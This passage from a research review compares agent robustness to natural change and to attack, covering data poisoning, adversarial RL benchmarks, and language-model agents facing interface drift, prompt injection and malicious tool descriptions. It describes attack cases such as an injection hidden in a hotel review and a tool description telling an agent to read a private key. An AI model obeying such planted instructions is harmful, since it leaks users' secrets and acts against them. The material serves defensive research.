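Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, warn that existing detectors can't distinguish real drift from false data that imitate it. An attacker can trigger needless retraining or delay the response to a real change. In a system that retrains on recent examples, the attacker may also supply the data used to train the new model.

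Korycki and Krawczyk's own detector uses a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct normal data. It signals drift when reconstruction gets worse, and its training method reduces the influence of suspicious examples. They report that it withstood planted examples well in their experiments. This kind of defence depends on false data looking different from a real change. If the attacker copies a real change exactly, no detector that uses only the stream can tell them apart.

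*Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) shows that common drift detectors miss certain patterns of real change. A system may therefore overlook a real change, as well as react to one that never happened.

Agents that adapt through the text or history they read have the same difficulty. Run and Ding list context poisoning, which means planting misleading material in that history, as an open problem alongside out-of-date context. Discarding old entries helps with out-of-date context but can make a recently planted entry more influential.

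### Hostile changes that are real

Whether a report is true and whether someone hostile caused it are separate matters. The delivery agent could meet any of these four cases:

| | Reports are true | Reports are false |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody hostile | Snow slows Route A | A faulty phone app marks parcels late |
| Someone hostile | A rival blocks Route A | A rival falsifies Route A's reports |

To choose today's road, the agent only needs to know whether Route A is really slower. It should avoid a blocked road no matter who blocked it. The rival's intentions matter for predicting later delays, because the rival may move the roadblock to Route B once the van switches, while snowfall doesn't depend on which route the van takes.

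When fraudsters change their methods, the change is hostile but usually real. Suppose a bank's program blocks payments above £500 to new accounts, and fraudsters start sending £450 instead. The new payments really are fraudulent, so the program should learn from them. If it dismissed them as planted data, it would miss the fraud. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) points out that this kind of change depends on the classifier in use, whereas most methods for detecting change assume that it doesn't. Each new rule gives the fraudsters a reason to try something else. They could also falsify the bank's records of which payments were fraudulent, and the program would then face data that could have come from either a real change or tampering.

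Another learner can cause real change without wanting to harm anyone. When the second firm's van learned to use Route A more often, the delivery agent's chance of arriving on time there fell to 0.66. The agent should move to Route B, as it would in snow. If it distrusted the reports and stayed, it would lose 0.04 deliveries per trip. The van may change its route in response, but that doesn't make the earlier reports false.

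### An attacker who comes and goes

An attacker may be active only some of the time. A policy that always guards against the strongest attack gives up reward when the attacker is inactive. In *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024) instead let the agent adapt to an attacker who falsifies its observations. At the start of each episode, the agent chooses a policy based on the rewards from earlier episodes.

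It has been proved that no learner can guarantee sublinear regret against every possible policy with only a polynomial dependence on the size of the problem, even if the attacker can only show the true state or one false alternative in each state. One defense is therefore to train a small set of policies beforehand. A new policy is worth adding only if no random mixture of the existing ones does at least as well against every attacker. During use, the agent chooses among the policies with EXP3, a bandit algorithm.

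For K policies and episodes of H steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1, the average regret per episode after T episodes is at most:

2H √(K log K / T) + gap

The gap is the most the agent could gain against any one attacker by using a policy outside the set. With five policies and 800 episodes, the first term is about a fifth of the largest possible return. In some problems, however, the number of policies needed to keep the gap small grows exponentially with H.

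On the simulated robot Ant, an adaptive agent with a set of five policies scored 5,769 without an attack and 4,312 under the strongest one. The best competing method scored 5,596 and 3,164. On Half-Cheetah, however, a competitor scored 5,365 under one attack, higher than the adaptive agent's 5,089. Finding the best policy in the set took up to 800 episodes, and training took about twice as long as for earlier methods.

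Liu and colleagues also tested attackers on Ant that switched on and off, either at regular intervals or at random. The adaptive agent earned more on average than the fixed policies, but the timing of these attacks didn't depend on which policy the agent was using. A more capable attacker could wait until the agent favoured a policy with little protection before attacking. The bandit guarantee holds for any sequence of attacks, but only relative to the best single policy against that same sequence.

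The method also assumes that no one has tampered with the rewards. An attacker who could falsify both the rewards and the observations could steer the agent's choice of policy, much as Jun and colleagues' attacker steered a bandit algorithm's choice of arm.

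## Whether robustness to attack carries over to changed conditions

Pinto and colleagues found that simulated robots trained against an adversary coped better with new masses and frictions than robots trained without one. To test whether robustness to attack carries over in general, researchers have to measure both kinds of robustness in a defended agent and an ordinary one that differ only in their training. Robustness has carried over if the defended agent does better both against attacks designed to beat it and under changes that nobody tailored to either agent. To test the opposite direction, they would train an agent on varied conditions without an attacker, then see whether it resists an attacker who has studied it.

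An agent that loses less of its score when conditions change can still score lower than one that loses more. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) gives results for Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot. An ordinary agent scored 10,985 in normal conditions and 6,411 when random noise disturbed its observations. An agent trained against false observations scored 5,881 in normal conditions and 5,798 with noise. Noise lowered the defended agent's score by only 1% and the ordinary agent's by 42%, yet the ordinary agent still scored higher. Under the most damaging attack on each agent, the defended agent scored 3,584 and the ordinary one −51. The defence clearly helped against attack, but an owner who expected only noisy sensors would have had a higher-scoring agent without it.

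### Atari games with altered pictures

The best-known evidence that robustness to attack does not carry over to changed conditions comes from Atari games. In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, Korkmaz (2023) compared agents that play from the screen image. Some were trained with a standard form of deep Q-learning, and others with either SA-DDQN, which adds Zhang and colleagues' 2020 penalty to Q-learning, or RADIAL. Both defences train an agent to keep choosing the same action when an attacker slightly alters the pixels.

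Korkmaz altered the picture without using any information about the agent's policy. The changes included blurring it, rotating it by a few degrees, shifting it by a pixel or two and changing its brightness and contrast. For brightness and contrast, each pixel value s became αs + β, where α sets the contrast and β the brightness. The harm to an agent is its impact score:

Impact = (normal score − score with the altered picture) / (normal score − lowest possible score)

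An impact of 0 means the change did no harm, and 1 means the score fell to the game's minimum. A Pong agent whose score drops from 21 to 0, halfway to the minimum, has an impact of 0.5.

The most striking result was for brightness changes with β between 3.1 and 20, where the impact was close to 1 for an adversarially trained agent and negligible for the ordinarily trained one. Korkmaz concludes that ordinary training produces more robust agents than these defences do.

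The results in the table are more mixed. They show the effect of six changes in two games, with the same settings for all three agents.

| Change | BankHeist: SA-DDQN | BankHeist: RADIAL | BankHeist: ordinary | Pong: SA-DDQN | Pong: RADIAL | Pong: ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.881 | 0.959 | 0.971 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.996 |
| Compression artefacts | 0.960 | 1.0 | 0.984 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.962 |
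| Change of perspective | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.992 | 1.0 | 0.996 |
| Blur | 0.003 | 0.985 | 0.983 | 0.805 | 0.901 | 1.0 |
| Rotation | 1.0 | 0.992 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.99 |
| Shift | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.989 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Most changes ruined every agent's performance, including rotating the BankHeist image by just 1.4 degrees. The ordinary agent's performance drop under these changes was already near 1, so the defended agents had almost no room to do worse, and the largest differences are in their favour. Blur in BankHeist barely affected SA-DDQN (a drop of 0.003, against 0.983 for the ordinary agent), and SA-DDQN's drop is never more than 0.038 larger than the ordinary agent's anywhere in the table.

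The case against the defences therefore depends on the tests in which Korkmaz gradually varied the strength of a change. The two sets of results are compatible if defended agents fail under milder changes than undefended agents do, and all the agents fail under changes as strong as those in the table.

Changes chosen without using the agent's policy can also be as harmful as an attack. In the game JamesBond, a computed attack on the ordinary agent had an impact of 0.45. A change in brightness and contrast had an impact of 0.91, even though it altered the picture less according to a measure of visual similarity. However, the attack searched for the smallest change that would alter the agent's action, and a search for the most harmful change might have done more damage.

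### Fine detail and broad patterns

Korkmaz explains the results by the kind of visual pattern that each change affects. A picture is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency patterns vary slowly across the screen, as overall brightness does, and high-frequency patterns carry edges and speckle. If F(u, v) is the strength of the pattern with frequencies u and v in the two directions, the energy at frequency f is:

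E(f) = Σ |F(u, v)|², summed over all u and v whose maximum is f

In the game Riverraid, the attack added energy at high frequencies and compression removed it. Changes in brightness, contrast and perspective reduced energy at low frequencies. Korkmaz argues that training an agent to resist high-frequency disturbances makes it more vulnerable to disturbances at other frequencies. This could happen if the agent learns to ignore fine detail and rely more on broad patterns.

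The account fits the brightness result and SA-DDQN's resistance to blur, which removes fine detail. But in BankHeist, RADIAL did not resist blur, and compression, which also removes fine detail, ruined both defended agents' scores. Korkmaz measured the frequencies in the disturbances rather than each agent's sensitivity to them. A more direct test would add disturbances of equal energy at one frequency at a time and compare the agents' scores.

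No independent replication has turned up. *Adversarial Training Blocks Generalization in Neural Policies* is an earlier workshop version of the same work, with SA-DDQN as the only defence. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), also by Korkmaz, restates the finding and adds that ordinary and adversarially trained agents are sensitive to different patterns in the image.

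All these experiments alter the images the agent sees and keep the alteration fixed during play. The rules of the game and the rewards stay the same as in training. The agents' failures show that they generalise badly to new images, but the experiments do not test how a defended agent would adapt to dynamics or rewards that change over time.

### Robots with changed physics

Results from 2026 suggest the opposite. Chen and colleagues trained agents with 20 algorithms, then froze the agents and tested them under 220 altered conditions. In 212 of these, a physical condition such as gravity, friction, wind or motor strength differed from training. The other eight were attacks that altered the agent's actions.

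The clearest comparison involves ATLA, which trains an agent against a learned attacker that falsifies its observations. Chen and colleagues added ATLA to IQL, a standard algorithm that learns from recorded data. Adding ATLA raised the average score by 3.8 points (95% interval 0.8 to 6.4), on a scale with reference scores at 0 and 100. So training against false observations seems to have helped somewhat with changed physics.

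Agents that learned by acting in the simulator gained slightly more. A group of three methods, two of which train against false observations, beat their standard versions by 5.5 points on average. RARL, which disturbs the physics during training, and domain randomisation, which varies it, gained 6.6 points. The intervals overlap so much that either group could be better.

In a separate set of 44 tests, domain randomisation did best when the dynamics changed or actions took effect late, while a version of ATLA with memory and an added penalty did best when the observations or actions were disturbed. But the two methods build on different learning algorithms, which may explain part of each one's lead. That version of ATLA lost more than half its normal score when several changes occurred together.

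These findings are compatible with Korkmaz's. Most of Chen and colleagues' agents received positions and speeds instead of images, so a change like a brighter screen doesn't apply to them. Whether robustness to attack carries over may depend both on the method and on whether the natural change resembles the disturbances used in training.

### Objects on a kitchen counter

Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, tested the same kind of change with and without an attacker. They used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make and serve onion soup. In their tests, one policy controlled both cooks. Up to three things could change before each game. An onion or a dish might appear on an empty counter, or some onions might appear in an empty pot.

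One test used random placements. In the other, an attacker used the policy's gradients to find the placements that should most disrupt the agent's usual actions. Under the criterion given earlier, the second test is an attack because its placements depend on the agent's policy, while the random placements are bad luck. The table gives average scores over the six kitchen layouts.

| Training | Normal kitchen | Random placements | Chosen placements |
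|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with extra practice | 374 | 46 | 18 |
| RADIAL | 248 | 64 | 44 |
| Varied starting kitchens | 368 | 193 | 129 |
| Boosted adversarial training | 418 | 249 | 164 |

Random placements alone reduced the ordinary agent's score by 88%. The attacker reduced it further, but most of the loss came from the agent's inability to handle an onion in an unexpected place.

RADIAL had trained these agents to resist tiny numerical errors in their observations, not stray onions. That robustness partly carried over, raising the average score with random placements from 46 to 64. However, the RADIAL agents scored lower than the ordinary agent in two of the six kitchens, and RADIAL reduced the score in normal play by a third.

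Training on the relevant kind of change worked much better. Boosted adversarial training, Wang and Liu's method, first teaches the agent to act in altered kitchens much as it did in the normal one, then continues with reinforcement learning. Without that first stage, an agent that fails completely in the altered kitchens would earn no rewards to learn from.

The agent that practised in varied kitchens is weak evidence that preparing for change also protects against attack, because half its altered kitchens came from the attacker. Agents that had trained with a variety of partners and no attacker are better evidence, because they resisted the chosen placements better than agents that had only played with copies of themselves. After both groups had extra practice with copies of themselves, most of the remaining advantage was in a single kitchen.

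### The lava bridge and the two boxes

The 2017 gridworlds by Leike and colleagues, small maps on which an agent moves one cell at a time, include separate tests for changed conditions and for adversaries. The agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each step.

In the test for changed conditions, the agent learns to reach the goal by crossing a bridge over a lava lake. The bridge then moves up or down by one cell. The agent can succeed by observing where the lava is and adjusting its path. It could also learn a cautious route that stays as far from the lava as possible, so that a small shift does no harm.

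In the friend-or-foe test, the agent starts in one of three rooms and chooses between two boxes, one of which holds a reward. In the first room, a friend uses the agent's past choices to predict which box it will pick and puts the reward there. In the second, a foe makes the same prediction but puts the reward in the box the agent is least likely to pick. In the third, the placement is random. The agent should therefore stick to one box with the friend and choose unpredictably with the foe. Unpredictable moves would be fatal beside the lava, so no single way of choosing actions suits both tests.

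The 2017 baselines were two deep reinforcement-learning algorithms, Rainbow and A2C. With the bridge moved, Rainbow averaged −72.5 and A2C −78.5. Some agents ran straight into the lava, and others bumped into the same wall until the episode ended. In the friend-or-foe rooms, A2C learned a randomised policy and did almost as well as possible in all three. Rainbow relied on the random moves it made to explore. In the foe's room, it learned to push against a wall until a random move sent it left or right. This stopped working late in training, when the rate of random moves fell to 1%.

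A2C therefore passed the adversarial test and failed the one with changed conditions, which shows that an algorithm can do well on one and badly on the other. However, the two tests weren't equally hard, because A2C had trained against the foe but had never seen the moved bridge. The researchers also trained a new agent for each environment, so no agent took both tests.

### Language models in the same gridworlds

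Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned the gridworlds into text and gave them to four language models. The prompt showed the map, identified the agent's symbol and listed the four possible moves, but did not explain the goal or the dangers. Each model played 100 episodes of each environment. The estimated maximum score is about 40 in both tests.

| Model | Changed conditions (lava) | Friend or foe |
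|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | −34.9 | 22.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | −34.1 | 32.5 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −54.7 | 27.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | −6.5 | 38.4 |

All four models did far better with the boxes than with the lava, but this doesn't show that they handle adversaries better than change. They had not trained on the original lava map, so the map with the moved bridge was unfamiliar to them rather than changed. In one episode, GPT-5-mini went around the lava and reached the goal in ten steps. In another, it failed after reasoning that it was directly below the safe gap when it was still below a lava cell. Such failures look like errors in reading a map made of text characters.

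The friend-or-foe score combines all three rooms, and Çağatan and Zhao do not report the foe's room separately. A model that did well with the friend could therefore get a respectable total despite doing badly with the foe. The prompt also included only moves from the current episode, so a model could not learn from earlier episodes which box had held the reward.

Qwen3-235B-Thinking's score also gives reason to doubt that the foe was effective. If the model took about four steps to reach a box, its score implies that it found the reward in about 85% of episodes. A foe that predicts well should hold any player to half the rewards in its room. If the three rooms came up equally often, even a player who always found the reward in the other two would succeed in only 83% of episodes. Chance or an uneven mix of rooms might explain the higher figure, but so would a foe that had little record of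 the model's past choices to predict from.

Çağatan and Zhao also used reinforcement learning to train four smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. All four started with average scores between −52 and −60 on the lava map and learned to cross it. The researchers did not train these models in the friend-or-foe rooms, so there is no way to tell whether learning one task affected the other. All the models in the table date from 2025, and the abilities of the much stronger models that have appeared since cannot be judged from these scores.

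### Change that continues during use

The agents in these experiments had finished training before they were tested, so none of the results concern an agent that keeps learning. Most of the tests also change the conditions once and then hold them fixed. Chen and colleagues include a motor that gradually weakens and one whose strength rises and falls, but they average these with fixed changes when they compare methods on altered dynamics.

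Researchers have done even less to test whether robustness to changed conditions carries over to attacks. Chen and colleagues' score for disturbed observations combines three kinds of random noise with two strengths of attack, so an agent trained only on varied physics could score well without resisting the attacks. A proper test would train a new attacker against such an agent, as Tseng and colleagues did with the defended Go programs.

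An experiment on continuing change could let an ordinary agent and a defended one keep learning while friction slowly rises, and measure how long each takes to recover its speed. The defended agent might take longer to recover, because SA-DDQN and RADIAL train an agent not to react to small differences, and the first signs of a worn joint may be differences of this kind.

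## Language-model agents facing changed tools and hostile instructions

An agent built on a language model learns to use a tool by reading the tool's name, description and input fields in its context. This lets the agent adapt to changes without retraining, but it also lets an attacker influence the agent through the same text. Suppose the delivery agent books each trip through a software tool, and the developer renames the field "road" to "route". The manager also installs the rival's free traffic tool, whose description includes an instruction to always avoid Route A. The agent should accept the new field name and ignore the rival's instruction, although both reach it as new text.

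### Interface drift

Interface drift means harmless changes to the names, descriptions or formats of the tools an agent uses. Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026), in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, write a tool's interface as I = (d, s, C), where d is the description, s is the schema (the list of fields and their types), and C is the set of tools the agent can choose from. They changed each part without changing what the tools do, by adding out-of-date examples to descriptions, renaming fields, and adding distractor tools whose descriptions overlapped with the right tool's.

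The main tests used Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. On 300 tasks from DICE-BENCH, which hides the details of a request in a conversation, all the changes together lowered accuracy from 0.763 to 0.713. When applied separately, the description changes reduced the number of correct answers by 4, the schema changes by 2, and a single distractor tool by 14. Almost all the loss therefore came from giving the model another tool to choose.

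SchemaShield-Lite, a repair layer, uses ordinary code to check each call for a valid tool name, the required fields and the right structure. If a call fails, the model receives a list of the errors and tries again. If the call names no tool, the model must first pick one from the list of visible tools.

| Accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B after drift | DICE-BENCH, 300 tasks | BFCL, 200 single requests |
|---|---|---|
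| No repair | 0.717 | 0.580 |
| SchemaShield-Lite | 0.813 | 0.805 |
| Tasks lost to drift that repair recovered | 19 of 22 | 33 of 45 |

In separate runs, a second try without the error list reached only 0.727 and 0.610. Repair broke none of the calls that were already right. Part of the gain came from fixing mistakes that the model also made with unchanged tools, so the recovery from drift was smaller than the rise in accuracy.

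The benefit of repair depends on the model. Llama-4-Scout often left out the tool's name, and repair recovered only 1 of its 11 lost tasks. GPT-4o-mini had little to recover, because drift lowered its accuracy only from 0.865 to 0.840. The researchers invented the changes they tested and compared them with 11 entries in the official change logs of Notion and Stripe. Nine entries resembled the invented changes, and the other two were larger restructurings that the tests do not cover.

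### Names or meanings

Developers often train an agent on records of a stronger model's tool use. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, tested whether agents trained this way learn what actions do or just memorise their names. In 16 simulated environments, they replaced the names of actions with synonyms or meaningless symbols, but kept a full description of each action. The table shows some of the scores.

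| Environment and agent | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shop: GPT-3.5, no such training | 46 | 56 | 51 |
| Online shop: mid-sized AgentLM, trained | 61 | 4 | 3 |
| Science tasks: Qwen3-8B before training | 60 | 55 | 51 |
| Science tasks: Qwen3-8B after training | 86 | 67 | 60 |

After the "click" action was renamed "press", one trained agent kept trying to click even after error messages listed the valid actions. Untrained agents almost never used the old names.

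Training did teach Qwen3-8B some meaning, since it scored higher after training than before, whichever names were used. Agents without this training also failed. GPT-5-mini's score in the online shop fell from 36 to 1 when the names were replaced with symbols.

Gu and colleagues also offered agents both names for each action and measured which they preferred. For K tasks, where n_old and n_new count the uses of each name in a task:

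Interface reliance = exp[(1/K) Σ log((n_old + 1) / (n_new + 1))]

A value of 1 means no preference. In simulated household tasks, the mid-sized AgentLM scored 15.5 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.96. In the online shop, AgentLM scored 1.00, even though renaming had ruined its performance there. An agent may show no preference when both names work and still fail when the old one is removed, so this measure can't replace the renaming test.

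The ordinary score can also mislead a developer deciding when to stop training. Early in Qwen3-8B's training on database tasks, its score rose with the original names but fell with new ones. The score with new names recovered only with further training.

### Altered inputs and faulty tools

Interface drift is one of several ways an agent's inputs can change. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) altered four inputs: the user's request, the procedures the agent must follow, the context from earlier work, and the tools' interfaces. It removed needed information from each, added irrelevant information or introduced errors, for a total of 12 kinds of alteration. Every task remained solvable, though the agent sometimes had to ask for the missing information.

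Ten models attempted 25 tasks from APEX-Agents, which covers work in banking, consulting and law, and 25 from Toolathlon, which covers work across several software applications. Each model attempted every task once without alteration and once with each of the 12 kinds of alteration.

| Model | APEX-Agents, unaltered | Altered | Toolathlon, unaltered | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 | 80.6 | 34.0 | 29.7 |
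| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 68.2 | 32.0 | 28.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 | 80.3 | 32.0 | 24.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 | 28.0 | 21.4 |
| Average of all ten | 70.3 | 55.0 | 25.0 | 18.4 |

Every model did worse on both sets, with average losses of 21.8% on APEX-Agents and 26.4% on Toolathlon. Scores on unaltered tasks did not predict the losses well. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest unaltered score on APEX-Agents and lost nearly half of it, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 4%. More capable models tended to lose less, but with ten models the trend was not statistically significant.

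In Xu and colleagues' tests of one model, Hunyuan-3-High, replacing a tool's description lowered success by 21 percentage points, compared with about 4 for adding a fake tool and 5 for removing a real one. Chattopadhyay and colleagues had instead found that extra tools did more harm than edited descriptions. The results probably differ because Xu and colleagues' new descriptions were false. One described a file reader as able to open only certain types of file. A false description causes no error message, and a schema check wouldn't catch it either. Each group contained only about 20 cases, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

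Xu and colleagues also read the records of 30 runs, covering 13 tasks, in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed after an alteration but had completed the same task without it. In 27 of the runs, the model never mentioned that anything might be wrong, and in the other three it did not mention that its input might have been altered. Most often, it accepted a wrong value and used it through to the end of the run.

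*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models with user noise, such as vague or contradictory requests, and tool noise, such as error messages and incomplete or false results. Accuracy fell by 20.8% on average. In a set of customer-service tasks, GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 0.81 to 0.72 with user noise and to 0.61 with tool noise. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model can often guess what a user meant but cannot reconstruct a fact that a tool failed to return.

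Whether this noise counts as an attack depends on the model. The researchers tuned the instructions for their noise generator to do as much harm as possible to a reference agent, such as OpenAI's o3, and then used the same instructions for every model. For the other models, the noise was an unusual condition rather than an attack. Tool noise lowered o3's customer-service score by 19%, the smallest percentage drop of any model, so the tuning seems to have made the noise difficult in general rather than exploiting weaknesses specific to o3.

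### Training with noise

Some of the same researchers tried noisy training as a remedy. In *Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026), agents practise each task both with and without noise. Training starts without noise. When the success rate with noise comes within 5 percentage points of the rate without it, the noise becomes harder and appears in more of the practice runs, up to half of them. The algorithm compares noisy runs only with other noisy runs, so it doesn't penalise an agent for getting a harder version of the task.

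Qwen3-32B's average success rate across six parts of AgentNoiseBench was 21.5% before this training, 27.5% after standard reinforcement learning, and 32.1% after the noisy version. Chen and colleagues also report gains on ordinary benchmarks, so the extra robustness did not seem to reduce normal performance. However, the training and test noise were of nearly the same types. The experiments also didn't include an attacker, and an agent that has learned to work around a misleading result has not necessarily learned to resist an instruction planted in one.

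### Why planted instructions work

Prompt injection means planting instructions in text that a language-model agent reads while working. For example, an attacker might hide a request to transfer money in a hotel review that a travel-booking agent will read. The attacker doesn't need access to the model or the user, only a place to post text that the agent will read.

Hostile instructions work because the model receives the user's instructions and everything it reads as one stream of text. Developers can label the parts and train the model to give the user priority, but nothing guarantees that it will. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the agent can't tell from the text alone whether an adversary wrote it. The agent also often has to act on what it reads. If a user asks it to pay the bill in a certain file, the payee and the amount have to come from that file.

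Ma and colleagues tested ten defences, first with a fixed attack and then with an adaptive one. In the adaptive attack, another language model, Gemini-3.1-Pro, writes an injection, receives a count of how many times it succeeded, and revises it. The model gets six attempts and no information about which defence the agent uses. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded against an agent running on GPT-4o-mini.

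| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | A classifier blocks text that looks like an injection | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | Another classifier of this type | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | A language model removes injected instructions | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | A plan limits the agent's actions, and a model checks instructions for conflicts with the task | 2.6% | 6.4% |

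The filters did worst when the user asked the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, such as an online to-do list. The adaptive attack got past PIGuard in 54% of these cases, compared with 17% when the user had specified everything. An injection can look like an ordinary to-do entry, so a filter has nothing unusual to detect.

A low attack success rate doesn't always reflect a good defence. The fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence. The table shows how much a fixed test can overstate protection, but GPT-4o-mini is too old and small for the results to show how often attacks on current agents succeed. Attackers with more resources do better. Ma and colleagues report that Nasr and others pushed success rates above 90% against many published defences by using the model's parameters and full knowledge of the defence, often with human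 help.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attacker that improved its methods for extracting secrets from a model over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A check written in ordinary code examined each answer before the user received it, and no secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks. Such a check suits a secret the developer knows in advance, but it is harder to write one that recognises a wrong payment.

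### Limiting what untrusted text can do

Other defences limit what the agent can do after reading a planted instruction, so they don't have to recognise the instruction. CaMeL turns the user's request into a fixed program and controls which data can reach which action. Progent restricts the agent's access to tools and updates the restrictions as the agent works. ROPE permits a sensitive value, such as a payee's account number, only if it traces back to the user.

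These defences held up much better in Ma and colleagues' tests. With Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, attacks succeeded at most 11% of the time however much the user had left open. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but with four of the five models it also reduced completion of ordinary tasks the most. DRIFT lowered the completion rate of Claude Haiku 4.5 from 70% to 46%, while Progent and ROPE caused drops of at most 7 percentage points.

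Estimates of how well a single defence works vary with the attack. Progent's developers reported that their own adaptive attacks succeeded roughly 0.5% to 4.2% of the time, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026). Ma and colleagues' attacker succeeded 7.7% of the time with GPT-4o-mini.

Defences can disrupt ordinary work much more when outside text contains useful instructions. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) note in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of the 97 user tasks in AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, require the agent to revise its plan as it goes. A defence can therefore ignore all outside instructions in AgentDojo with little effect on ordinary work. They built 60 tasks in which the agent must revise its plan and follow at least one harmless instruction from a third party, such as an instruction on a checkout page to log in first.

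Defences that had done well on older benchmarks did badly on these tasks. PIGuard and ProtectAI confused helpful instructions with hostile ones, and agents using them completed almost no tasks. CaMeL and DRIFT relied too heavily on the initial plan, and Progent had trouble setting the right permissions for a larger set of tools. These results are direct evidence that the two goals conflict, because the restrictions that stopped hostile instructions also stopped agents from responding to helpful ones.

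### Hostile tool descriptions

Tool descriptions are an especially useful place for an attacker to plant instructions, because agents use them to decide what to do. Many agents get them through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. Each server that provides tools also supplies their names and descriptions, and the host program puts these into the model's context. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) found that host programs trusted this text without checking it.

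Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *MCPTox*, added malicious tools to the tool lists from 45 real servers. In one example, the description of a supposed security tool says that the agent must read a private key before any file operation. The agent never has to call the malicious tool, because it does the harm with a legitimate tool after reading the description. Across 20 model settings, the attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average, and models recognised and refused them in less than 3% of cases.

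Attackers have also used this route outside the laboratory. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the ClawHavoc campaign, in which attackers placed nearly 1,200 malicious skills in a major marketplace for agents. Skills are reusable packages of instructions and code, and these stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets.

*Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) proposes isolated planning as a defence against tool descriptions that influence how agents use other tools. *TRUSTDESC* (2026) instead replaces the supplier's description with one generated from the tool's code. In a test with two competing versions of a tool, an adaptive attacker renamed parts of the code in flattering terms so that agents would prefer its version. Agents chose that version between 44.7% and 67.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference, and the rate did not rise steadily with repeated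 attempts.

An accurate description does not guarantee that a tool will behave well, and a malicious tool may also behave well until the agent trusts it. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trust No Tool*, studied tools that answer normally while an agent tries them out and do harm only when a later call meets a hidden condition. They paired each dangerous action with a similar safe one and scored defences as follows:

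Score = max(0, 100 − 2M − 1.5N)

M is the percentage of malicious actions the defence accepts, and N is the percentage of safe actions it rejects. A defence that accepts everything or rejects everything scores zero. The paper's own defence judges each action in light of the tool's earlier behaviour. It accepted 4.2% of malicious actions and rejected 5% of safe ones, for a score of 84. On data unlike its training data, it scored 57.

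### What each remedy leaves open

When the booking tool's field changes from "road" to "route", a schema check rejects the old name and the agent tries again with the new one. The same check doesn't protect against the rival's traffic tool, because a call that avoids Route A is valid no matter who wrote the advice behind it. Chattopadhyay and colleagues warn that repair could even hide an attack that adds a malicious tool, and they recommend checking where new tools come from.

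A defence that isolates untrusted text could prevent the traffic tool's advice from affecting the booking. But it wouldn't help with the renamed field, because the agent would still send "road" and the call would still fail. It could make matters worse if the agent relies on an error message to learn the new name and the defence treats that message as untrusted. A company that wants protection from both problems therefore needs a remedy for each, and a rule for which sources may change what the agent knows about its tools.

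A description generated from code could help with both problems. It would include the new field name as soon as the code changed, and the rival's advice about Route A would never reach the agent. However, the developer would need access to the code, and the tool could still return false traffic reports.

### Whether adaptable agents are easier to deceive

An agent that readily follows new tool descriptions may also be more likely to follow hostile ones. No published study seems to have measured both tendencies in the same agents under matched conditions, but several results are relevant.

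Wang and colleagues found that more capable models were often easier to attack in the MCPTox tests, which they attribute to better instruction-following. GPT-4o-mini lost little accuracy when interfaces changed in Chattopadhyay and colleagues' tests, but 61.8% of the MCPTox attacks on it succeeded. These results fit the suspected tradeoff between adapting to change and resisting attack, but they come from one model in two unrelated tests.

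The closest measurement is of a different useful habit, asking the user for missing details. *ASPI* (Sehwag, Shan and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that had complete instructions with agents that first had to ask for a missing detail. Attacks on o3 succeeded 1.8% of the time when it had complete instructions and 34.0% when it had to ask. For Gemini-3-Flash, the rate rose from 2.2% to 35.7%. When an agent asked, the attacker could put text into the reply, which many real attackers couldn't do. Most of the increase came through this channel, which the agent trusted, while the effect of waiting for an answer varied between models.

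Agents may be able to adapt to changed tools without becoming more vulnerable to hostile instructions. To use a renamed field, an agent only has to believe what a description says about the tool it describes. The MCPTox attacks worked by giving orders about other tools, which an honest description seldom needs to do. Researchers could test this by giving the same hostile descriptions to Gu and colleagues' agents before and after training. If the agents that keep using old names also ignored the hostile orders, teaching them to adapt would make them less secure unless they also learned to limit which instructions they follow from a description.

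## How evaluations confuse the two goals, and how to keep them apart

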